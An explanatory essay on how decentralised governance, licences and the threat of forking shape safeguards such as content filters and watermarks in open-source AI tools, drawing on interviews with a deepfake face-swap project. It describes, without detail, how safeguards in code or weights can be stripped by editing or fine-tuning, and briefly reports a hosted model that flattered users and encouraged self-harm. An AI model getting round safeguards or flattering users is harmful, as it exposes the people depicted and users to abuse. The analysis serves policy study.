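# How decentralised governance and the threat of forking affect safeguards in open-source AI projects

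## Who decides in an open-source AI project, and what a fork is

Open-source software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Much of AI depends on it. Researchers train models with open-source libraries, and hobbyists use open-source programs at home to make pictures, cloned voices and face swaps. Anyone who dislikes the direction of an open-source project may copy it and develop the copy separately. Programmers call this forking, and the copy a fork.

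Forking complicates efforts to make these tools less harmful. Suppose the maintainers of a face-swap program, who decide which changes to accept, consider adding a content filter that checks each picture and refuses to process nudity. Some makers of deepfake software have told interviewers that this would be pointless, because users would move to a copy without the filter. Default settings, licence terms, forum rules and choices about training data can also reduce harm. Whether the objection holds for each safeguard depends on who can add it, who can remove it, and how much of the project a fork keeps.

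### Code, weights and hosted services

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Model weights are a file of numbers, often billions of them, that a computer arrives at by training on data. These numbers determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A programmer can read source code, find a filter and delete it, but nobody can read weights that way, so changing what a model will do usually means training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

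An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The report treats "open source model" as a narrower term because the developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and code private. According to the report, people still disagree about whether a model with restrictions on use can count as open source.

The operator of a hosted AI service keeps the code and weights on its own computers, so it can monitor users' requests, block some of them, and replace the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight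 model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

### The official version

A project keeps its code in a repository, a store that records every change and who made it. Thousands of copies may exist, but contributors treat one as authoritative. The power to change that copy is called commit access. An outsider who has written a filter sends the project a pull request, which is a proposal to add it. Someone with commit access reviews the proposal and decides whether to merge it. According to Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, a change officially becomes part of the project when someone merges it into the main branch.

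Titles are a poor guide to who holds this power. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* notes that in some projects the maintainers are the only people with commit access, while in others they are the people named in the introductory file. Many projects also hardly use technical locks. The Subversion project, which makes an older tool for tracking changes to code, has for two decades given its committers the technical ability to change anything and asked them to stay within their own areas, and Fogel reports no serious trouble from this. In many projects full commit access also carries a vote on project-wide questions, so the people who could merge a filter would also vote on whether to have it.

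Most users install a packaged release by name from a registry such as PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, and never look at the repository. Whoever controls the registry account that publishes a package decides what those users receive.

### Four forms of governance

In the simplest arrangement, one person makes the final decisions. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers defer to its creator, Linus Torvalds. Open Source Guides notes that small projects work this way by default because they start with only one or two maintainers. Such a leader can quickly add or reject a filter, even against everyone's advice. In *Chapter 4. Social and Political Infrastructure* of Producing Open Source Software, Fogel argues that even these leaders are not true dictators, because contributors can always take a copy of the code and leave.

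In other projects, a core team makes the decisions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, runs two widely used libraries this way: GPT-NeoX, for training language models, and LM Evaluation Harness, for testing them. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 language-model projects, including one from EleutherAI. That developer said the team values outside input, but "we are the decision makers", because thousands of people rely on the evaluation library in production and a careless change would break their work. For less critical projects, EleutherAI lets volunteers organise themselves on Discord, a chat platform.

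Core teams often work by consensus, and much of that consensus is silent. *Consensus-based Democracy*, in *Producing Open Source Software*, describes a developer who commits a small bug fix as implicitly proposing that everyone agrees with it. If nobody objects, the matter is settled. This works for bug fixes, but people will object to a content filter that half the users resent, so a contested safeguard needs someone willing to force a decision under this kind of governance.

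In the third arrangement, a company controls the project. Meta's Llama models are the standard example. Meta developed them with little outside collaboration, and it can choose whether to respond to users' requests. It also keeps some control after release. Linåker and colleagues explain that the licence requires people who publish altered versions to keep the Llama trademark in the name, and that users above certain size thresholds need a special licence. According to Red Hat's *understanding open source governance models*, some companies publish open-source code but take no outside contributions, or take them only from people who sign a contributor agreement.

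PyTorch, a framework that many AI systems run on, is an example of the fourth arrangement. Meta led it for years and then donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. A foundation gives a project a home that no single company owns, and it can accept donations on the project's behalf. It does not have to decide what goes into the code. At the Apache Foundation, which hosts many projects, active contributors take part and vote as individuals rather than on behalf of an employer.

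Real projects mix these forms, so a project can look more decentralised than it is. BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, had more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations sorted into working groups, but only the company Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its Chief Scientific Officer held final authority. Training a large model takes one big, expensive run, and somebody has to control it. Contributors can change a line of code in a minute, even after months of dispute, but whoever has the computers chooses what the model learns from, and that choice is expensive to change later.

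### Two kinds of fork

Most forks are harmless. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, contributors normally press a button marked "fork" to make a personal copy of a project, change that copy and send the change back as a pull request. *Forks*, in *Producing Open Source Software*, calls this a development fork. Maintainers worry about hard forks, in which a group that disagrees with the project's direction sets up a copy meant to continue as a rival or separate project. The original is then "upstream" of the fork, and the people and projects that use or copy the original are "downstream".

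From outside, the two are difficult to tell apart. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, interviewed 18 owners of hard forks or of the projects they came from, and found that many hard forks had grown slowly out of copies that people made in order to contribute. Some people press the button merely to bookmark a project. The number of forks on a project's page is therefore weak evidence that anyone is competing with it. (The phrase "social fork" is best avoided. Zhou and colleagues use it for the friendly kind, and Fogel gives it as another name for the hostile kind.)

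For model weights, the counterpart of a fork is a derivative model, made by further training or otherwise altering a published one. Weights have no routine equivalent of the pull request. Developers release fine-tuned versions of Llama under separate names and don't normally expect Meta to merge them.

### What a copy leaves behind

People who fork a project can copy all of its code, its change history and any published weights, but not its trademark, money, web domain, package name or chat server. The moderators who answer questions and remove abusive posts decide for themselves whether to join the fork.

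When a project forks, its official repository and its package names can end up with different groups, as happened with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building applications in which several AI agents work together. In November 2024, two of its creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, continued it as AG2 under a new organisation that promised open governance. Microsoft kept the official repository, but AG2 had the package names, so users who ran the usual command to install "pyautogen" got the fork. Microsoft told users in *confusion created by forks* (2024) that it was locked out of administering that package. Its *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* adds that many of its team members could no longer take part on Discord. Microsoft later regained control of the package, according to a notice on the AutoGen package page.

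Trust is the least tangible of these assets and probably the most important. Fogel holds that the "real" project after a split is whichever side enough developers and users regard as the project, and that no objective fact decides the question. In practice, control of the name usually settles it, so he advises people who fork to take "the code and not the name". An unfiltered copy of a project with a filter therefore starts with the same abilities as the original but no reputation.

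### Freedom 0 and copyleft

Open-source developers often object to safeguards on principle. The principle is usually Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. It is the first of four freedoms listed in *What is Free Software?* by the GNU Project, which has campaigned for free software (in the sense of liberty, not price) since the 1980s. The others are the freedoms to study and change the program, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies.

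The free software definition states that code which arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not conflict with Freedom 0, because users remain free to remove that code and share the result. The GNU Project calls such code a nuisance, but it still counts a face-swap program with a content filter that refuses nude images as free software. A licence that forbids making nude images falls outside the definition because it restricts the purposes for which people may run the program. The same is true of other use-restricted licences, which permit copying but forbid listed uses.

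Some free licences include a condition called copyleft. GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that anyone who redistributes the program, changed or not, must pass on the same freedoms under the same terms. The author claims copyright and grants permission only on that condition. The Affero licence, a variant, extends the duty to people who run a changed version as a public service. If a website removes a filter from such a program and offers the result to visitors, it must publish its modified code. Copyleft thus does not stop people from removing a safeguard, but it makes the change public.

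The licence is also hard to change. Contributors normally own the copyright in what they wrote, so a project with 300 contributors may have 300 owners. To add a ban on sexual deepfakes, the maintainers would need every owner's consent, or would have to rewrite the code of those who refused or could not be reached. A separate guide, also titled *What is copyleft?*, presents this difficulty as a strength, an assurance that the software will stay free. Contributors can avoid the problem by signing their rights over to one body at the start. Even then, the change would bind only new versions. A free licence cannot be revoked for people who have complied with it, so anyone could fork the last version released under the old terms.

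AutoGen's code was under the MIT licence, which has no copyleft condition, so AG2 could adopt different terms for its own releases without asking hundreds of people for permission.

### Who can add a safeguard, and who can remove it

Safeguards differ most in where they are applied. Casper and colleagues consider a filter outside the model trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Changes to the weights are harder to undo, though enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model. Filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the harmful material, holds up better in some areas. It seems to last when developers leave out a whole technical field, but not when they try to shape a simple tendency such as rudeness. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also rates data filtering as more robust, but calls the methods for open-weight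 models immature overall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that watermarks, hidden marks that identify an output as machine-made, help to trace an image after the fact. They do not prevent misuse or reliably survive a skilled attacker.

| Safeguard | Who can add it | Who can remove it | What removal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter in the code | Anyone who can merge into the official version | Anyone with a copy of the code | A small edit, or finding a copy that someone else has edited |
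| Watermark | Maintainers, in the code that writes the output; developers, in the weights | Anyone running the code; sometimes anyone holding the output | A small edit if the mark is in the code; more skill if it is in the weights or already in the image |
| Safe default setting | Maintainers | Any user, without a fork | Knowing that the setting exists and wanting to change it |
| Refusal of user support | Moderators and whoever owns the forum | Nobody can overrule it there; others can open a new forum | Finding people who know the software and will keep answering questions |
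| Use-restricted licence | The copyright holders, for new versions | Only the copyright holders; a user can ignore it | No technical work, but some legal risk |
| Filtering of training data | Whoever trains the model, before training | Anyone with the weights, suitable data and computing power | Further training: cheap for simple tendencies, dearer for whole technical fields |
| Checks on a hosted server | The operator | Only the operator; users can try to trick the checks or run their own copy | Skill at evasion, or suitable hardware and a public copy of the model |

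The work described in the last column does not all fall on the same people. One capable programmer can delete a filter and publish the result, and everyone else then only has to find that copy and trust it enough to run it. The same is true of a model that someone has fine-tuned and uploaded. A rival support forum, however, needs volunteers for as long as it runs. A default setting is technically the weakest item in the table, but each user has to change it separately, and a user who never opens the settings menu leaves it in place.

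## What theory predicts when anyone can leave with the code

A filter is easy to delete, but users and contributors still have to decide whether to leave a project over it. The standard theory of such decisions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm they buy from or an organisation they belong to gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave.

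One of Hirschman's examples is a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, so the school loses the people best able to explain what is wrong with it. A face-swap project that refuses to add a content filter could similarly lose the contributors who wanted one, and those who remain would be less likely to add it later.

Hirschman later explained that he had treated exit as nearly effortless and voice as harder, since complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. He qualified this because of the American protests of 1970. Leaving is easier still in open source, because people who fork a project keep all of its code and can compete with it, whereas a customer who changes shops gives up the old shop's goods. *Understanding Community Reactions to Change* (Charleux, Mione and Viseur, 2024) applies Hirschman's framework to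 open-source contributors, using cases from more than two decades in which software producers changed their business models.

Hirschman also distinguished leaving a private good from leaving a public one. People can escape a town's bad restaurants by moving away, but they can't escape a national problem so easily. Forking likewise suits people who want to escape a safeguard better than people who want to impose one. A user who dislikes a filter gets what he wants from an unfiltered copy, but a developer who wants other people's software to have a filter gains little by forking, because the people she worries about can keep using the original version.

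### A right that people seldom use

The programmer Eric Raymond (1998) observed in *Homesteading the Noosphere* that open-source licences let anyone fork a project, but unwritten customs of ownership discourage it. Developers give their work away and earn reputation in return. Someone who forks a project publicly accuses its maintainers of a wrong decision and makes other developers less confident that their own gifts will earn them credit. *Forking Protocol*, a guide by someone who had been involved in several forks, quotes Raymond's rule that developers fork only "under plea of dire necessity", with much public justification and a new name.

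This custom restrains people who want a good reputation among programmers, but someone who anonymously uploads an unfiltered face-swap program has no such reputation to lose.

In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, Karl Fogel argues that the possibility of a fork usually affects a project more than actual forks do. Because a split tends to hurt everyone, people become more willing to compromise as the threat grows, and a leader who has made bad decisions usually backs down before contributors revolt. *Governance without rules* argues that the same pressure allows open-source projects to run on light, flexible governance. This pressure can weaken or strengthen safeguards, since maintainers who fear a split may drop a filter that contributors resent or accept one that respected contributors demand.

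Other writers value forking mainly as insurance, since it lets people continue a project when they no longer trust its owner. After Oracle acquired the company that owned MySQL, a widely used database, people could carry on with MariaDB, a fork begun by MySQL's original developer. Contributors who distrusted the governance of the office suite OpenOffice left to make LibreOffice. Forking can also preserve harmful software, because strangers can revive a face-swap program that its makers abandoned on grounds of conscience.

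### How a fork took over GCC

GCC is a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. In 1997 a group unhappy with how its maintainers were running it started a fork called EGCS. According to Fogel's *Producing Open Source Software*, the group came from Cygnus, a company whose programmers were among GCC's most active developers. They accepted improvements faster than GCC's maintainers did, but never presented EGCS as the new official version.

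EGCS grew popular, and some major operating system distributors began to ship it as their standard compiler. About two years after the split, GCC's maintainers adopted the EGCS code as the new GCC. In Hirschman's terms, the developers brought about change by leaving the project (exit) after failing to do so by arguing for it from within (voice).

The EGCS case shows that a fork can win, but much of its success would be hard to repeat with an unfiltered face-swap program. EGCS had experienced programmers from the start and offered faster improvement, which nearly every compiler user wants. Distributors also did much of the switching for users. An unfiltered copy mainly attracts people whom the filter obstructs, and a distributor may have good reason not to promote it.

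### The maintainers' choice, step by step

Suppose the maintainers of a face-swap program propose a nudity filter. Each user or contributor can accept it, complain, or leave for a copy of the program without it. Sensible maintainers try to predict these reactions before proposing a change.

The political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder turned Hirschman's ideas into a game with this structure in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017). The players are a government and a citizen, or a group of citizens. The government has taken a benefit from the citizen, and the game sets the value of that benefit at 1 and measures everything else against it. The maintainers can stand in for the government and a user for the citizen. The filter takes away the user's ability to process any picture he likes, and gives the maintainers something they want, such as less abuse of their program.

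The outcome depends on three other quantities:

- *E* is the value to the user of leaving for an unfiltered copy, where staying and putting up with the filter counts as 0.
- *L* is the value to the maintainers of keeping this user.
- *c* is the cost to the user of complaining.

| What happens | User receives | Maintainers receive |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the filter | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| User leaves without complaining | *E* | 1 |
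| User complains and the maintainers withdraw the filter | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| User complains, they ignore him, and he leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| User complains, they ignore him, and he stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A user whose complaint has failed will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If *E* is 0 or less, the maintainers can ignore him and keep both the filter and the user. If *E* is greater than 0, they must choose between keeping the filter, worth 1, and keeping the user, worth *L*, so they withdraw the filter only if *L* is greater than 1. The user can foresee this, so he complains only when complaining will work and will leave him at least as well off as going straight to the copy.

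Being able to leave is therefore necessary for influence but not sufficient. When makers of deepfake software say that users would move to an unfiltered copy, their claim is about *E*. Whether the move would hurt the project depends on *L*. Someone who downloads the program and never reports a bug may have an excellent alternative but no influence. Suppose the maintainers value the filter at 1, a programmer who fixes half of the bugs at 3, and each casual user at 0.01. They would drop the filter to keep the programmer, but they would drop it for casual users only if more than a hundred were about to leave together.

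Easy forking also makes disagreement harder to see. If *E* is greater than 1 − *c*, the user leaves silently, even though a complaint would have succeeded. And maintainers who expect to back down have little reason to propose the filter. If a project has no filter and no arguments about filters, its maintainers may never have wanted one, or they may have been afraid of losing somebody. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* gives East Germany as an example of a country where a lack of open dissent was misleading. Most observers thought its government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until May 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and gave East Germans a way out.

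It is also not always good for the stronger side to give in, because, as Clark and colleagues point out, the lost benefit may have been an unfair advantage over other citizens. The ability to make a nude picture of someone without her consent fits that description.

In the game, the government keeps the whole benefit after the citizen leaves, but this payoff fits open source poorly. The benefit of a filter is that it reduces harm, and a user who moves to an unfiltered copy can do the same harm there. If everyone who would misuse the program leaves, the maintainers may keep little except a better reputation. This is the most serious form of the deepfake makers' objection, and its strength depends on how many of those people would leave.

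### What makes a threat to fork credible

People who threaten to fork need enough skilled developers to maintain the copy. Fogel advises against using the threat as a debating tactic, because everyone knows that a fork which fails to attract developers is unlikely to last long. He suggests looking at who would join. If the project's biggest complainer leaves with a few friends, the maintainers may have one less problem, but the departure of respected developers is a reason to reconsider. Programmers are also unlikely to join a fork that their employer opposes, even if they privately support it.

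*Power, the social cost we keep talking past in #FOSS*, which is mainly about social platforms, counts years of handling conflicts and moderating as part of the labour, along with writing code. A face-swap program with a busy help forum also needs some conflict handling and moderation.

Many people must share the grievance. But if more than half of a project's developers agree with the dissidents, Fogel notes, there is usually no need to fork, since the project can change course. A fork over a filter therefore suggests that the dissidents were a minority of developers or that the project's leader was stubborn. How easily users can switch also matters. They can switch in a few minutes to a copy that opens the same files and looks the same, but they will hesitate if they depend on add-ons and tutorials that work only with the original.

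An unfiltered copy can avoid most of these requirements if it never becomes a separate project. *Exit and voice in free/open source software* describes people who change their own copy of a program while remaining part of its community, as many companies do with Linux. It counts this as neither exit nor voice, because they need nobody's permission and give up none of the work already invested in the original. The publisher of an unfiltered face-swap program can do much the same by deleting the filter from each official release and uploading the result. He needs no team, because the official maintainers still fix the bugs.

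When a project adds a filter, it is nearly always believable that someone will publish a copy without it, but seldom believable that the community will leave. Maintainers who treat these predictions as the same will overestimate how much they would lose by adding a filter.

Even a credible threat to fork may not sway a leader who does not need the people making it. In July 2026, some developers wanted Linux to ban code written by AI. *Linus Torvalds* (Torres, 2026) reports that Torvalds promised to "very loudly ignore" them and told them to fork Linux or walk away. In the game's terms, he was saying that their *L* was below 1.

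### The unilateralist's curse

The prediction that somebody will publish an unfiltered copy has a mathematical basis. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each can misjudge whether the action would help. If the action is harmful, the harm occurs when just one member overestimates its value enough to take it. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain such a member, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

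In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1 and people's estimates are typically off by about 1, so each person has roughly a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the probability that any one person acts, and *N* the number of people who could. The probability that a given person does not act is 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody acts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one person acts is

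1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 500 people can publish an unfiltered copy of a program, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

This holds whatever the motives of the 500. Some may sincerely believe that filters do more harm than good, as in the original argument, and others may just want to make nude pictures. Only the first group is "cursed" in Bostrom and colleagues' sense, because the others are not trying to serve the common good.

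A 99% chance that a copy exists is a poor guide to how many people use it. The expected number of copies here is about five. If the official program has 10,000 users and each copy attracts 20 of them, the filter still applies to 99% of users. If a popular video tutorial recommends one of the copies, half of the users might switch. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it only covers whether someone publishes a copy. Each user still has to find and trust a copy, and then replace it when it goes out of date. But the few who take that trouble may be the people most determined to cause harm, so the filter may prevent a smaller share of harm than the share of users it applies to.

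Independence is also a strong assumption, because programmers read the same forums and often share opinions about what is acceptable. Suppose that in half of all communities a firm custom stops anyone from publishing an unfiltered copy, while in the other half each of the 500 programmers has a 2% chance of doing it. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the probability of at least one copy falls from 99% to about 50%. The maintainers can also affect *p*, because a filter that keeps blocking ordinary holiday photographs will give far more people a reason to remove it than one that rarely makes mistakes.

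The curse can also block a safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises when any member of a group can stop something useful. If a core team of ten requires everyone's consent, and each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good filter, the chance that somebody blocks it is 65%. A project that works by consensus can therefore fail to add a filter that nearly all its developers support, while any outsider can publish a copy without one.

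Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their information before acting. They can treat their own enthusiasm with suspicion, because being the only person in favour is evidence of a mistake. In one worked example, each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1, rather than above 0. Or they can leave the decision to a majority vote, an existing institution or even an arbitrary person, such as the tallest. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments that recombined DNA until they could discuss the risks together. The pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

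Voluntary restraint of this sort is easier among a few specialists who can find one another. Nobody knows everyone who might republish a face-swap program, and a vote would not bind people who didn't take part. The custom against forking that Raymond describes is probably the closest thing open source has to a remedy, but it is weakest among people who publish anonymously.

One reasonable objection to the unilateralist's curse is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have made up for too much deference in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against them.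 EGCS supports the objection, since a group went ahead without the official maintainers and everyone ended up with a better compiler. But if EGCS had failed, most of the harm would have fallen on its own developers, whereas the people who appear in deepfakes have no say in whether someone publishes an unfiltered copy.

### Forks as a way to keep the peace

Many developers see forking as a good way to end an argument. In his essay *Forks and Spoons*, Danny O'Brien (2026) argues that the free-software community would have torn itself apart long ago without it. One of his examples is the text editor Emacs, which the company Lucid forked in 1992 because it was tired of waiting for a new version. The two editors competed for two decades, each copying the other's best ideas, until Lucid's version declined and its users gradually returned to the original.

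O'Brien was writing about a new round of forks over code written by large language models. Vim Classic continues an older version of the text editor Vim, with a promise that only humans will maintain it. His other examples include Gram, Opentmux and Arcalibre. The organisers of Human Emacs have so far only threatened to fork. The Emacs project currently refuses AI-written code while it waits for the GNU Project to settle a policy. Dozens of people have signed a declaration that they will use and develop a version without such code whatever GNU decides.

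That declaration follows much of Fogel's advice. The signatories say they raise the possibility of a fork with hesitation, and admit that earlier Emacs forks were contentious and not always successful. They have also published their names and opened a mailing list before the decision, so GNU can see who might leave.

In these disputes, the people leaving want a stricter rule than the original project has. O'Brien argues that this puts them at a disadvantage. Programmers who use AI can copy any code from the human-only fork, but the fork's rule bars it from using theirs. He also expects AI users to write and repair software faster, at least at first. A split over a content filter would be more even, because the filtered project and the unfiltered copy could adopt each other's improvements, licences permitting.

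A vote can settle the same argument without a fork, though some of those outvoted may still have to leave. In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a non-profit association that hosts open-source projects, voted by 358 to 144 to ban projects written mostly by AI, with about half of active members voting (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepts that Codeberg was entitled to impose the ban but regrets how deeply such questions are splitting open source. He also doubts that anyone can tell what "mostly" means in a program that people and AI systems keep changing together.

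O'Brien admits he does not know which side is right. The two branches rest on different predictions about the future, and he would like to see both tried. This is a good argument when each side lives with the results of its own choice. If Vim Classic develops more slowly, that mainly affects people who chose it. But much of the harm from an unfiltered face-swap program falls on the people in the pictures, who may never have used either version. A fork can end the dispute between developers without making those people any better off.

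### Where the reasoning runs out

Two maintainers could agree with every step above and still disagree about a particular filter, because one expects a few determined users to leave and the other expects to lose most of the active contributors. The game is consistent with either estimate, so it can't settle which is correct. Finding out requires counts of how often people fork and what they remove, and histories of projects that added a filter.

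Motives are also difficult to judge from outside. A maintainer who leaves out a filter because he fears a split behaves the same way as one who never wanted a filter and uses the risk of a split as an excuse.

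## What deepfake developers said about forks and filters

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed members of an open-source face-swap project whose leaders had considered a filter against pornography and decided not to build one. One of those leaders predicted that users would move to an unfiltered copy if the project added a filter.

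### The project and the interviews

The project's program puts one person's face onto another person's body in a video. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, and the project's original leader copied it to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. More than 500 people were often online at once in the project's chat server and forum, asking for help and sharing their videos.

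The leaders picked new leaders from people who had contributed code or made impressive deepfakes. They discussed development and moderation in private channels and had broad discretion over both, so they could have merged a filter without asking users.

Widder and colleagues do not name the project. They chose it because it had taken a public stand against harmful uses and was unusually willing to discuss ethics. They also wanted an extreme case where the ethical problem would be hard to miss. They cite a 2019 study that found 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it showing female celebrities.

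Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a recruitment message together with the leaders, and one of them posted it in the chat server. Eleven people completed semi-structured interviews, in which Widder had prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. Most took about an hour by teleconference, and two took place in text chat. He also watched discussions in the chat server and work on GitHub.

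All eleven participants identified as male. Most came from the United States or Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. Their median programming experience was seven years, and their median time with the project was two years. Some wrote or tested code, some moderated or helped users, and others used the program as a hobby or for paid work.

Recruiting this way reaches people who read the project's chat server and don't mind talking about ethics. It misses people who download the program, make pornography with it and never speak to the developers, and the leaders were trying to predict how those people would behave.

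### Why the leaders decided against a filter

The leaders had discussed two technical safeguards. One was a content filter that would use image recognition to stop people making pornography. The other was a watermark, either visible or hidden in the file, that would identify a video as a deepfake.

Many participants saw "no point" in either, because anyone can read and change open-source code. One said that if the developers built in a restriction, "someone [can] just rip it out again". The code does allow this, but we can't infer from that how many users would bother.

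Other developers disliked forcing restrictions on people, which they said would require them to "actively invade our user systems". A maintainer who holds this objection would reject a filter even if nobody could fork the program. The objection is also stricter than the free software definition, which allows filters that users can remove.

One leader argued that if "a load of limitations" were built into the program, somebody would fork the code and "everyone would start using the fork". He called this "shooting yourself in the foot", because the filter would move people from a community with ethical guidelines and moderators to one with neither.

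He was describing a hypothetical fork, and his example assumes a filter that hinders every user, which makes it plausible that they would all leave. A filter that blocks only nudity would give people who make political satire or film effects much less reason to leave. The users with a strong reason to leave would be those making pornography, and the project already banned them from its forums when it found them, so losing them would do it very little harm.

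So the leader's argument needs one of two assumptions. One is that the fork would also attract ordinary users, perhaps because the filter makes mistakes or because they resent it on principle. The other is that the project's rules stop some people from making pornography who would make it if they could use the fork. Both are possible, but the interviews contain no evidence of how many people would be affected in either case.

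### Other reasons for doing nothing

Participants gave several arguments besides the one about forks. Many thought deepfake technology would advance whatever they did. One leader, discussing how likely it was that someone had used the program to try to influence an election, said those people would otherwise have used another app, since finding one is easy compared with making a face swap. Another participant compared the developers to people who make paint and canvas, and several mentioned Photoshop. On this view, users are responsible for what they make, so a filter would be unnecessary even if it worked.

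One participant recalled that GitHub had removed a program used by music pirates and that copies of its code then spread widely. This is weaker evidence about filters than it looks, because removing a program gives all its users a reason to look for a copy, while a filter gives that reason only to the users it obstructs.

Leaders also spoke as if the licence had settled the matter, though the GPL does not stop maintainers from adding a filter to their own version. "There is no takesies-backsies," one participant said of the GPL. He was right that changing the licence would be hard, especially as some past contributors were anonymous. Widder and colleagues point out that one leader who lamented his lack of control had helped to choose the licence. When they asked a moderator whether anyone had thought of giving up open source, he said it would "kill the project", partly because fewer people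 would offer free help.

The leaders gave so many reasons for rejecting filters that it is hard to say how much the fear of a fork mattered. A leader who thinks filters are pointless, intrusive and likely to cause a split might still reject them if a split became impossible. Widder and colleagues show that the fork argument was part of the leaders' reasoning, but their interviews cannot show that it decided the outcome.

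The researchers are cautious about their own method. People's accounts of themselves can be a poor guide to how they behave, and open-source communities differ too much for one project to represent them all. The leaders also had some reason to present themselves as having done what they could. The project never released a filter, so there were no departures to count. Even if the leader's prediction was right, whether it justified leaving out the filter is a separate moral question.

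### The participant who thought a filter would work

One participant disagreed with the leaders. He said people who want to make harmful pornography are not very interested in how the program works and "just want the end result". They already had to do a lot of manual work and set up the software's whole environment. He thought a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", though "very good programmers" could take it out.

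Widder has since argued for this view. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview with the body that approves open-source licences, he called such a restriction a "speed bump" that slows people down and stops some of them. He argued that preventing even 10% of harmful uses (an illustrative figure) would matter a great deal to the women concerned. He makes a similar point about licences in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), comparing the problem of misuse to computer security, where professionals know that no measure stops every attack and so start with the weaknesses that are most harmful and most likely to attract attackers.

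The dissenting participant's argument fails if an unskilled user can find a copy without the filter in the first search result. Face-swap projects that added a filter are a better test of the argument than anyone's prediction.

Some participants already relied on the program's difficulty as a safeguard. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept it hard to use on purpose, to put off people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. But one developer said he wanted to make this area of computer science as accessible as possible, and the leaders were working to make the results more realistic. Each such improvement removes some of the protection that difficulty provided.

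### Refusing to help

The project used rules and moderators instead of a filter. It stated on its GitHub page that the program was for ethical uses only, and not for swapping faces without consent or with intent to hide that a video was fake. The chat server had a "Safe For Work" policy, under which moderators would immediately ban anyone who even discussed sexual material. The leaders also refused to give technical help to people making pornography.

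Refusing support is consistent with open-source principles, because Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose, doesn't oblige volunteers to help. One leader described refusal as the "best" control the project had. The program was difficult to use, so help from experienced people was valuable, and the leaders could withhold it without changing the code.

The developers applied the ban to all pornography because they couldn't check consent. One leader said he had no objection to pornography as such, but a user asking for help might be making a video of his own wife or of a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter. The leader was not going to take the time to find out which. A total ban spared moderators these judgements but also turned away some people who had done nothing wrong.

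The rule was easy to evade because people who make pornography can avoid mentioning it. As one leader put it, "they're not going to tell us". Members of the community also disagreed about what was wrong. Some participants thought it acceptable to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent as long as nobody else saw it.

Crash logs are technical reports that help developers find out why a program failed. One project leader sometimes learned from them that people were using his software for pornography. He said he tried not to read that part, and admitted that one could argue he should ban the users as soon as he saw it. But he used the logs to fix faults, and said, "I want to make the software better". He also believed that he could only discourage such users, since a ban from the forum would not stop them running the program. A ban would still have cut them off from help,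 which the leaders regarded as their best form of control. He had the evidence and authority to ban them, and no fork prevented him from doing so.

Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts were having clear effects. Their evidence is that users believed the developers were doing about all they could. This shows that the policy improved the developers' standing among users, but not whether people made less pornography.

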